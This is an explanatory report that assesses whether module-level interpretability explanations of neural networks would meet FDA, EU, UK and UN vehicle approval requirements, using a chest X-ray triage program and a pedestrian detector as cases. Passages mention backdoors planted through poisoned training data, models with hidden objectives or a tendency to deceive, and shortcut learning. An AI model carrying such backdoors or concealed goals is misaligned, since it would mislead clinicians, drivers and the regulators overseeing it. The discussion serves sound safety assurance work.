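# Would module-level explanations of neural networks satisfy medical and vehicle regulators?

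## The question and the argument to be tested

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers show the network many examples, measure its errors, and let an algorithm adjust the weights until errors are rare enough. A learned component is any part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data. Regulators of medical devices and road vehicles now approve products that contain learned components.

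A regulator can find out very little about a learned component by reading its source code. The code describes the arithmetic, and much the same code can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours. The two systems differ in their weights, which often number in the millions and are unlabelled. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

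*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers of ordinary safety-critical software start from written requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and test the parts as they assemble them. They carry the key safety requirements through every stage. Developers of a learned component instead train it, measure its performance against criteria such as the number of false alarms, and retrain it until it performs well enough, without anyone writing down how to recognise a tumour, for example.

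The network may therefore have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns manufacturers about this in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It gives the example of a model that relies on demographic information because patients of one group happened to have the disease more often in the training set. The agency adds that such errors are hard to spot in a complex model because the variables the model uses may mean nothing to a human reader.

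Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out how the network computes its outputs. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for this research. It has to examine the inside of the network, and it has to establish cause and effect by intervening there, for instance by switching a part off and seeing what changes. Researchers often describe their findings in terms of modules, which are parts of a trained network (groups of neurons or weights, say) that they say each perform one function. A module-level explanation states which modules a network has, what each computes, and how together they produce the output. Whether such an explanation would satisfy a regulator depends on what the regulator is asking for, as two products illustrate.

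### A collapsed lung and a pedestrian

In July 2026 the FDA cleared CXRDetectAI, a program from the Texas company Neurocareai. It analyses frontal chest X-rays of adults for signs of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or fluid around the lung, and tags each study "critical" or "routine" in the hospital's image system so that specialists can read the urgent ones sooner. It does not mark the original image or remove any X-ray from the queue. The product's purpose, users and patients make up its intended use, the use for which an authority approves it. According to the summary published with the clearance letter from FDA (2026), the company tested the program on 839 X-rays that were not used in its training. The program flagged 97.4% of the 190 that showed a collapsed lung, missing about five, and did not give a collapsed-lung flag to 96.8% of the others.

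The second example is a pedestrian detector, a component found in many vehicles that takes camera images and reports where people appear in them. Here it serves an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work). McDermid and colleagues mention a typical error, in which a detector mistakes a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian. Developers have to trade such false alarms against missed pedestrians, and in a vehicle they may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a person.

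The two products differ in what happens after an error. A specialist still reads every X-ray, flagged or not, so an X-ray with a missed collapsed lung stays in the ordinary queue. When an automated vehicle misses a pedestrian, no person checks the result before the vehicle acts on it.

Here is an invented example of a module-level explanation of the X-ray software. One group of neurons responds to the thin line that the edge of a collapsed lung makes on the image. Another responds to dark areas without the usual lung markings, and the network flags the image when the two appear side by side. A radiologist would probably find this reassuring, but would be much less happy to learn that a further group responds to the lettering one hospital prints on its images.

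### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a product or part meets its written specification. Validation is objective evidence that the product meets the requirements of its intended use. If the specification of the X-ray software says that a result must reach the hospital's system within thirty seconds, an engineer can verify that with a clock. Validation has to show that the software finds collapsed lungs in the patients of American hospitals, on the X-ray machines those hospitals own. A product can pass verification and still fail validation if the people who wrote the specification left something out.

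Machine-learning researchers use "validation" for a step in training, in which they tune a model and choose between versions of it. The FDA guidance asks manufacturers not to use the word this way in their applications, and from here on this report uses it only in its regulatory sense.

An engineer can write a specification for a neural network as a whole, such as finding a given proportion of collapsed lungs while raising no more than a given number of false alarms, and check the network against it. There is no specification for a neuron or a group of neurons, so the engineer cannot verify the network's internal parts in the same way.

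### Three demands that share a name

People who ask for "explainability" often want different things. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) used the difference between verification and validation to separate what various communities mean when they ask "Why?" of an AI. For regulated products, it helps to separate three demands.

An assessor, the person who examines an approval file for an authority or an independent body, wants evidence that the product works. The test on 839 X-rays is such evidence, and so is the test behind an earlier clearance, from August 2023, for a similar program by the Indian company Qure.ai. The company had trained that program mostly on X-rays from India, with only 3.9% from the United States, and then tested it on X-rays from American hospitals that had supplied no training data. According to the clearance summary published by FDA, the program flagged 190 of 201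 collapsed lungs. An assessor can understand that result without knowing how the network recognises a collapsed lung. Neurocareai had to compare its program with one already on the market, but both companies keep their algorithms secret. In its summary, it therefore recorded "assumed differences in the algorithmic components" and argued that they raised no new questions of safety.

Engineers and the auditors who check their work want traceability, meaning documented links from each requirement and hazard to the design element that handles it and the test that checks it. For the pedestrian detector, one chain might run from the hazard of hitting someone at dusk to a requirement to detect people at a certain distance in low light, and then to a design element and a test. The design element could be a few hundred lines of code in conventional software, but in a learned component it is the entire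 network, which also handles every other requirement about pedestrians. For this reason, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety arguments which rely on traceability or on an understanding of components do not fully carry over to AI.

The remaining demand is for an explanation that people can use, and different people need it at different times. According to McDermid and colleagues, a clinician needs one when deciding whether to act on an output, a patient needs one to challenge the output, and an accident investigator needs one afterwards to learn what went wrong and how to prevent it. They doubt that a running explanation would help a driver. They also say that any technical method can at most show which features influenced an output, not justify them. Somebody has to go back to the people who chose the training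 data and decided which errors to tolerate for a justification.

A product can meet one of these demands and fail to meet the others. CXRDetectAI passed with good test results, but it gives the radiologist a tag with no reasons. An attractive on-screen explanation could please a clinician without showing how often the software is right.

### The argument

The argument for using module-level explanations in regulation is mostly that they could serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a claim might be that the detector finds pedestrians in the rain, the evidence might be a set of test drives, and the argument would explain why those drives support the claim. Assurance evidence is anything an assessor accepts as support for a claim in a safety case or an approval file. Lee and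 colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies to classify what goes into safety cases, list "mechanistic" evidence as one type, alongside test results, expert judgement, formal proof and data from operation. Writers on safety cases therefore already recognise mechanistic evidence, but an authority may or may not accept it.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that regulators demand safety guarantees they can verify, and that testing behaviour alone cannot provide them. Applied to medical devices and vehicles, the argument has three premises.

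1. The authority's rules leave room for evidence about how a network works inside.
2. Researchers can show that a module-level explanation is accurate and nearly complete.
3. An accurate explanation supports what the authority wants to know, beyond what testing shows.

If all three hold, a module-level explanation would count as assurance evidence.

Premise 1 is about law and official practice. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, find that regulations on AI set requirements for the outcome, such as output that users can interpret, without naming a method for achieving it. Module-level explanations could therefore serve as evidence, but a rule that does not mention them gives an assessor no reason to ask for them. The sections on medical device and vehicle regulators' requirements examine this premise.

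Premise 2 concerns the state of the research and contains two tests, faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers test it by intervening on the network's parts. For example, if a module supposedly detects the edge of the lung, disabling it should impair that ability and nothing else. Completeness is how much of the network's behaviour the explanation accounts for. It matters because the unexplained part could contain a shortcut. An explanation that is right about 95% of a vehicle network's behaviour would give little assurance if the other 5% included its response to pedestrians in wheelchairs.

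Even people who want the research to succeed have reasons for doubt. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* lists eight requirements for an audit of a network's internals and finds that current methods fail two critical ones. They cannot yet locate the relevant parts of large networks automatically, and they cannot translate their findings into a domain expert's terms with measured coverage. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable explanations can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Lan and colleagues say that findings are underused in medical AI and autonomous systems because the people who would rely on them cannot certify that they are valid. The section on what a module-level explanation is and how researchers obtain one gives the background for this premise, and the section on accuracy tests it.

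Premise 3 is the easiest to take for granted. In its favour, Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out very different computations, one relying on sound features and the other on shortcuts, and that testing cannot tell them apart until something fails in use. McDermid and colleagues give a milder example from intensive care, comparing two networks built to advise on patients on ventilators. The slightly more accurate network (87.1% against 86.5%) gave noticeable weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on the things a clinician would consider. McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance figures alone are not enough to judge such a tool. Their conclusion is fair, but they reached it by ranking the inputs by influence, which falls far short of a module-level explanation, and a test broken down by age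 and gender might have raised the same questions.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a sharper objection in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, despite the paper's title. They hold that behavioural tests suffice for claims about bias and bounded robustness, and that evidence from inside the network becomes necessary for claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. An X-ray classifier is unlikely to have a hidden objective. If Seth and Sankarapu are right, the premise holds for medical devices and vehicles only where the authority wants to know that something else is absent, most obviously a shortcut. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". The section on whether an accurate explanation would count as evidence of safety examines this premise. If it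 is false, the problem is more serious than if premise 2 is false, because better interpretability methods would not fix it.

The argument covers only the assessor's demand for evidence. Traceability and explanations for clinicians, patients and investigators have separate sections, because a module-level explanation could help an engineer or a crash investigator even if it is useless to an assessor.

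### What "satisfy" could mean

Much of the disagreement about regulators and explanations comes from the word "satisfy", which could mean three things here. The rules could require a module-level explanation, so that a regulator would refuse a manufacturer who left it out. The explanation could be sufficient alone, so that an assessor would need nothing else. Or the assessor could accept it as one piece of evidence to weigh along with clinical tests, test drives and reports from use.

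The conclusion of the three-premise argument is that regulators would accept an explanation as one item among others. It doesn't follow that anybody must supply one. Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside networks to play a larger part, but they do not ask for a near-term legal mandate. They propose adding this evidence to the voluntary arrangements under which outside evaluators already examine the most advanced models before release. They also say that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

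Another reason to doubt that module-level explanations would be enough for medical devices and vehicles, however mature the research, is that validation concerns a product in use. Even a perfect explanation of the X-ray network would not show how many badly exposed images a given hospital produces, or whether its radiologists look at the "critical" tag.

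## What medical device regulators require of a learned component

Premise 1 is that an authority's rules allow for evidence about how a network works inside. Before selling a medical device, a manufacturer must assemble a file of evidence and, for all but the lowest-risk products, submit it to an authority or an independent body. The simplest way to test the premise is to go through that file part by part.

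### The routes to the American market

Most manufacturers of AI devices use FDA's 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If they work differently, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the evidence has to show that the new device is at least as safe and effective. According to FDA, a device with AI can even be equivalent to one without it. The manufacturer has to compare the two devices but need not explain either, so Neurocareai could use a predicate whose algorithm was secret.

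When a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request. The FDA grants the request if the rules for all devices, plus any "special controls" it writes for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Later devices of that type can use the 510(k) route but must meet the special controls. Software that triages medical images became a device type in 2018, when the FDA granted a De Novo request for a program that alerts specialists to suspected strokes.

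The special controls for triage software are binding, and one of them comes closer than any other American rule for such software to requiring an account of internal parts. Under it, the manufacturer must describe its algorithms in detail, including their inputs, outputs and limitations and "each major component or block". An engineer would probably take "block" to mean a box in a design diagram. In the X-ray software, the whole trained network might be a single box that scores the image, with one box before it to resize the image and one after it to turn the score into a tag.

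The highest-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA). The manufacturer must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate device, using what FDA regulations call valid scientific evidence. Evidence of effectiveness must normally come mainly from well-controlled investigations, though the FDA can also consider laboratory work when it assesses safety. A module-level explanation of a neural network could therefore be submitted in a PMA application as laboratory evidence about safety, but it could not normally replace a clinical study as proof that the device works.

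The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and most came through the 510(k) route. None appears to use generative AI.

### What goes in the file

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which contains its warning about shortcuts, explains how the agency expects manufacturers of AI devices to meet these legal tests. FDA guidance is not binding. "Should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed this guidance on the B-list, for documents that the agency will publish as resources permit, and the fiscal year ended in September 2026 without a final version. The agency has since made it a top priority for the following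 twelve months, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even as a draft, it describes in detail what an American assessor hopes to find in a file.

**Device description.** The manufacturer states that the device uses AI and describes its inputs and outputs, who will use it, where it fits in their work, and how the AI serves the intended use. For the X-ray software, a few sentences would probably be enough to explain that the network scores each image and the program tags the study "critical" when the score passes a threshold.

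In the risk assessment, the manufacturer lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what it has done about it. The FDA highlights risks that arise when people lack information or misunderstand it, for example because users may not easily understand the logic behind an output. An opaque model is therefore partly a hazard in itself, and a manufacturer could offer an explanation as the control for it. But the agency warns that merely telling people about a significant clinical risk may not control it adequately.

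**Data management.** The FDA observes that in an AI device "the model is part of the mechanism of action". It then asks how the manufacturer collected, cleaned, labelled and divided the data. It does not ask at this point what the model does internally, although a drug's mechanism of action is a description of what the drug does in the body.

Regulators ask that test data generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and that the developers have no access to the test data. At least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. If radiologists decided which X-rays show a collapsed lung, the file should give their number and qualifications, what each could see, and how much they disagreed.

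These requests are the FDA's main defence against shortcuts. The agency describes how a model can go wrong if every diseased patient was imaged on the same machine, or if photographs of melanomas tend to include a ruler. It also admits that the defence is weak when the test data contain the same coincidence as the training data, because the model will keep getting the right answers and the error may be very difficult to find.

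An account of a network's internal parts would most naturally go under model description and development. The FDA wants enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". The manufacturer describes the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), the features, the parameters, the measure of error that training reduced, and how it chose any thresholds. If the device contains several models, the FDA suggests a diagram of how their outputs combine.

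A practitioner could use all this information to train a network that performs just as well without knowing how it recognises a collapsed lung. Two networks trained to the same specification but with different random starting weights may work differently inside. The request for "a description of features" is the closest to a requirement to explain what the network has learned. It suits older programs, for which engineers chose the features themselves, such as the width of a shadow. In a deep network, the features emerge during training and nobody has a list of them.

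**Validation.** For some devices, the FDA puts more weight on the model's results alone. For software that helps radiologists diagnose, it usually relies on a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same kind of images with and without the software. The manufacturer should set the study plan and success criteria in advance and must not adjust the model after seeing the test results.

**Performance monitoring.** A model can get worse after it goes on sale because patients, diseases or X-ray machines change. The FDA encourages manufacturers to plan for this, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) file unless the special controls call for one. It may require one through a De Novo decision or as a condition of premarket approval (PMA). A manufacturer can also get advance permission for specified changes to the model under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations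 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

**Cybersecurity.** The FDA warns that attackers might tamper with training data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Saying that a network has no backdoor is a claim about absence, and Seth and Sankarapu consider evidence from inside the network necessary for such claims. The FDA's suggested controls include checking where data came from, cleaning it, training the model on hostile examples and monitoring its performance in use, but not inspecting the trained network.

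A model card is an optional short summary of the device for users and the public. The FDA provides a completed example for an imaginary program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The example has figures for 25,000 patients at five health systems, broken down by race, age, recording device and hospital. Its full entry for the model's architecture is "Convolutional Neural Network", a common type of network for images and signals.

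### Opacity and explanation in the draft guidance

The word "opacity" appears three times in the document's 64 pages. Each time, the FDA asks for more information about the model's data, performance or use, but not for an explanation of its internal workings. In the general principles, the FDA writes that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not correspond to any plausible biological mechanism, and it asks for representative data, subgroup results and clear communication with users. In the part on validation, it gives opacity as a reason a model may perform unexpectedly badly for some patients, and again asks for subgroup results. In the part on public summaries, it responds to opacity by asking manufacturers to publish more about their data and tests.

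Most uses of "explain" refer to what the manufacturer should explain to the agency, such as a difference between two sets of data. Most uses of "interpret" refer to a user reading an output. Explanation of the model itself comes up mainly in two appendices.

In the appendix on transparency, the FDA says that explanation tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase a user's confidence in its output, but warns that they "could also significantly mislead users" if the manufacturer has not designed and validated them well for those users. A typical visualisation is a heatmap, which colours the areas of an image that most influenced the output. If the X-ray software displayed one, the manufacturer would also need to test whether radiologists understood it and supply the results as evidence.

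In its appendix on usability, the FDA contrasts simple decision trees, which most users can follow, with deep neural networks, for which it thinks a complete explanation may not be feasible "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights". It proposes testing whether users can find and apply the information they need. The FDA was writing about users here, and did not discuss whether a specialist assessor with interpretability tools could understand more, or what such an assessor should do with the result.

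### The X-ray file in numbers

Test results provide much of the evidence in the file that an explanation might otherwise provide. The main figures for the X-ray software are its sensitivity (the proportion of collapsed lungs it flags) and its specificity (the proportion of other X-rays it leaves unflagged). The FDA wants each figure with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved the result. Applying a standard formula (Wilson's) to the two programs' published results gives the intervals below. The last row is an invented subgroup of patients over 80.

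| Figure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CXRDetectAI, sensitivity | 185 of 190 (97.4%) | 94.0% to 98.9% |
| CXRDetectAI, specificity | 628 of 649 (96.8%) | 95.1% to 97.9% |
| Qure.ai program, sensitivity | 190 of 201 (94.5%) | 90.5% to 96.9% |
| Invented subgroup, sensitivity | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 75.4% to 99.1% |

The FDA wants manufacturers to set a performance goal in advance and compare it with the lower end of the interval. This determines how many X-rays they need. Suppose the goal is a sensitivity of 90% and the manufacturer believes the true figure is 95%. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs about this many X-rays with a collapsed lung:

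n = [1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)]² ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 238

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. If 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, the manufacturer would have to collect about 12,000 consecutive X-rays to find 238 positive cases. Manufacturers therefore add positive cases to their test sets. In the CXRDetectAI test, 23% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung.

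Adding positive cases to a test leaves sensitivity unchanged but inflates the positive predictive value, which is the proportion of flags that are correct. In the CXRDetectAI test it was about 90%. At the hypothetical hospital, 10,000 X-rays would include 200 collapsed lungs. The program would flag about 195 of these and about 314 of the other 9,800 X-rays, so 38% of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable for a program that only reorders a queue, but the radiologists should know it, and predictive values are among the figures the FDA wants.

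The manufacturer should break the results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and make of equipment. A subgroup needs to be large enough for firm conclusions only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. In the invented subgroup above, the program missed only one collapsed lung, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 75%.

A quality check that rejects poor images before they reach the network can also make the software look more accurate than it is. The FDA points out that the rejected images may be the hard ones. Suppose the X-ray software rejected 10 of 200 images with a collapsed lung and flagged 185 of the remaining 190. The manufacturer could report a sensitivity of 97.4%, but counting the rejected images as misses would lower it to 92.5%. The FDA recommends reporting this worst case as well.

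An assessor with all these figures knows a good deal about how often the software fails and for whom. But subgroup results can expose a shortcut only if it depends on something that someone recorded. For example, if the network relied on a mark that technicians add to X-rays of very ill patients, and nobody had noted which images carried the mark, breaking down the results by age or hospital might not reveal the shortcut.

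### What the public can see

The FDA publishes a summary for most authorised devices, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. Researchers have repeatedly found that these summaries lack important information. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined 130 authorised devices and found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93 of them. They also trained their own networks to detect a collapsed lung, and performance dropped substantially when they tested a network trained on one hospital's X-rays on another's. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 46.1% gave detailed performance results.

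Both studies predate the draft guidance, and they measured only what manufacturers published, which is less than what the FDA saw. A module-level explanation sent to the FDA would be kept secret in the same way, so outsiders may have no way of knowing whether a manufacturer has already submitted one.

### The transparency principles

The regulators' most direct statement about explaining a model is in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which FDA wrote in 2024 with Health Canada and the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It defines a model's "logic" as information about how the model arrived at an output, or about the basis for its decision or action. "Explainability" is the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way that a person can understand. The agencies say sharing the logic is valuable "when this information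 is available and easily understood", because it helps people assess an output critically when making decisions about a patient.

A module-level explanation would fit this definition of logic well, but the two conditions are hard to meet. Somebody must have produced the explanation, and clinicians or patients must find it easy to understand. If nobody knows how the network works, the manufacturer can follow the principles without sharing an explanation. The principles are also only "considerations", with no legal force of their own.

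The same three agencies issued ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national authorities coordinate their rules, published its own set of ten in January 2025. They include using representative data, keeping test data separate, testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. They emphasise how well the clinician and the model perform together, and it helps if the clinician can interpret the output. A manufacturer can follow all ten without examining what any part of its network does.

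### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The X-ray software would therefore need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

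The regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in line with its intended use. Manufacturers must develop it according to the state of the art, with risk management, verification and validation. They must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which official EU guidance on software divides into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the output corresponds to a recognised clinical condition, that the software produces the output accurately and reliably, and that the output is useful for the intended patients. Because the first part relates the condition to the output alone, the manufacturer does not have to show that the network reached its answer by medically sensible steps.

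The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, though for devices in the middle risk classes it may examine the documentation for only a sample of them. It reviews the clinical evaluation and test results, can ask for more evidence, and audits the manufacturer regularly after granting the certificate.

A manufacturer could describe a network's parts under two items in the required documentation. The first covers the device's "principles of operation" and its "mode of action, scientifically demonstrated if necessary". The second is a general description of the key functional elements, including software where appropriate. The EU wrote these requirements for everything from syringes to heart valves, and a manufacturer of X-ray software can plausibly meet them by describing its pipeline. But the words "if necessary" give a notified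 body some discretion, and an assessor who doubted that a network was responding to the lung could cite them when asking for more. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties on transparency and human oversight.

### The United Kingdom

The MHRA regulates devices in Great Britain under 2002 regulations that are based on older European directives and contain no requirements specific to neural networks. It has nonetheless shown interest in how models work internally, and in 2022 it included an interpretability project, called Glass Box, in its programme for reforming the rules on software and AI. Its most specific published position on a model's logic is the one it shares with the FDA and Health Canada, which carries the same two conditions.

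Officials from both countries' regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA had published a discussion paper on the subject in August. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that it contains 26 questions, including some on a "competency-based approach" to evaluating devices before they go on sale and others on master files for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information without showing it to customers. A model developer could in principle include an account of the model's internal parts, which many device manufacturers could then rely on. However, the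 discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and neither the X-ray software nor the pedestrian detector is generative.

### Demanded, invited or excluded

No American, European or British rule described here requires manufacturers to explain what the parts of a trained network do. The American special control on "each major component or block" and the EU's "mode of action" requirement come closest, but manufacturers can satisfy both with a description at the level of a design diagram.

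The rules do not accept a module-level explanation, however good, as a substitute for testing. A 510(k) applicant has to show that its device performs as well as the predicate, a PMA applicant needs well-controlled investigations, and a European manufacturer needs a clinical evaluation.

Module-level explanations can satisfy medical device regulators only in the weakest of the three senses, in which an assessor accepts the explanation as one piece of evidence among others. The rules don't prevent this, and in the United States a manufacturer can propose it through the FDA's Q-Submission Program, which lets manufacturers discuss their plans with the agency before filing. The FDA particularly encourages these discussions when a manufacturer wants to use novel methods in validation. Premise 1 therefore holds for medical devices, but only in the sense that the rules permit such evidence.

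Manufacturers have little reason to use this freedom. Neither the rules nor the guidance specifies how much weight an assessor should give an account of a network's parts, so a manufacturer cannot count on it to shorten a clinical study. And if a company reports that one group of neurons responds to the lettering on a hospital's images, the assessor will probably ask for more tests, while a competitor that never examined the inside of its network would have no such finding to report.

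## What vehicle regulators require of a learned component

The FDA reviews a file on the X-ray software before any American hospital can buy it, but countries differ on whether an authority examines the evidence for a pedestrian detector before the vehicle goes on sale.

### Type approval and self-certification

The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom use type approval, in which an approval authority checks a representative vehicle and its documents against the rules before the manufacturer can sell vehicles of that type. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects and order recalls once the vehicles are on the road. An approval authority in the European Union could therefore read a module-level explanation before the first sale, while NHTSA might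 read one only when investigating a crash.

Two treaties reflect this split, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Members of the 1958 Agreement, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, adopt UN Regulations. These bind the countries that apply them, and those countries accept each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement includes the United States, Canada and China. Its members write global technical regulations, which have no force until a country puts them into its own law.

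The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations administers both treaties. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two matching texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States all supported them.

Regulation No. 185 has not yet entered into force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members of the 1958 Agreement six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month. The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and Inside Global Tech expects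 the EU to bring the UN regulation into its system as well.

### What the UN texts ask for

The two texts cover automated driving systems, including those that let a driver look away on a motorway but sometimes hand back control. They exclude driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, so the same pedestrian detector would fall under different rules in a car that has only driver assistance.

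The texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this to the World Forum in March 2026, according to the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN vehicle documents.

A rough calculation shows why a driving test alone would not be enough. Suppose that careful human drivers cause one death in every 100 million miles. A manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that its system does no worse, and its test vehicles have no fatal crash at all. They would have to drive this far:

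−ln(0.05) × 100 million ≈ 300 million miles

A hundred vehicles averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need almost 14 years to drive the test miles. By then the manufacturer would have retrained the network many times, and it would be unclear whether miles driven with earlier versions still counted.

The manufacturer must instead gather evidence from several sources. It must have an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it controls risk from the first design to the last vehicle on the road. It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It must also install a device that records safety-related data, and keep monitoring and reporting on the vehicles after it sells them.

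The safety case brings this evidence together. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, went through the January 2026 draft of the global technical regulation section by section for NHTSA. In that draft, the safety case consists of a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument made up of claims and evidence. An independent reviewer and then an assessor for the authority check the safety case, and the authority may run its own tests.

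In the safety concept, the manufacturer has to describe how it chose its test scenarios to cover "the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the system will meet, as GlobalAutoRegs records the wording. For the pedestrian detector, these would include a child running out between parked cars and a cyclist pushing a bicycle across the road at night. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a June 2026 amendment on how the system responds when something fails, for example by falling back on a different kind of sensor.

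The draft is most detailed on simulation. The Alliance complained that manufacturers would have to document even the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation tools. The June amendment added a requirement to document what each set of tools covers and identify its limitations. Manufacturers would therefore have to explain how the simulator works and where it fails, but these requirements don't apply to the learned component.

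### A competent and careful human driver

The draft's general standard is that the system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. The draft gives qualitative rules, such as that the system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its driving.

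Industry and consumer groups both find the standard too vague. The Alliance objects that the draft does not define the human baseline or specify how a manufacturer would show that its system matches it. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, calls the comparison "foundational as a general concept" but insufficient without objective criteria. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver would, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

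The vagueness helps the case for module-level explanations. A 510(k) applicant knows it must show equivalent performance, and an account of the network's parts cannot replace the performance figures. An ADS manufacturer must persuade an assessor that no unreasonable risk remains, but it can choose much of the evidence, and the texts do not limit that evidence to test results. However, the comparison with a human driver is about behaviour on the road. A manufacturer could explain every neuron in its pedestrian detector and still not know whether a careful driver would have seen a pedestrian sooner.

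Monitoring after sale also concerns behaviour. Manufacturers must quickly notify the authority of critical events and periodically report broader trends. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on warning signs that might reveal a dangerous system before it crashes. The researchers used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An authority can track a measure like this across a fleet without examining the network's internals.

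### Functions that are inadequate but not broken

Manufacturers mostly take their engineering methods from voluntary international standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation. For example, ISO 21448 applies when the camera works and the code has no bugs, but the pedestrian detector misses a woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. Most mistakes made by a trained network are of this kind.

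ISO 21448 calls the weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Here the weakness is poor detection at low contrast, and the coat and the hedge are the triggering condition. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
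|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A man crosses an empty street at noon, and the detector finds him in every test | A woman carries a cello across the road. Nobody tested this, but the detector would find her |
| Hazardous | Low sun dazzles the camera, so the developer adds radar or limits when the system may drive | A child in a cardboard costume. Nobody thought of it, and the detector would miss her |

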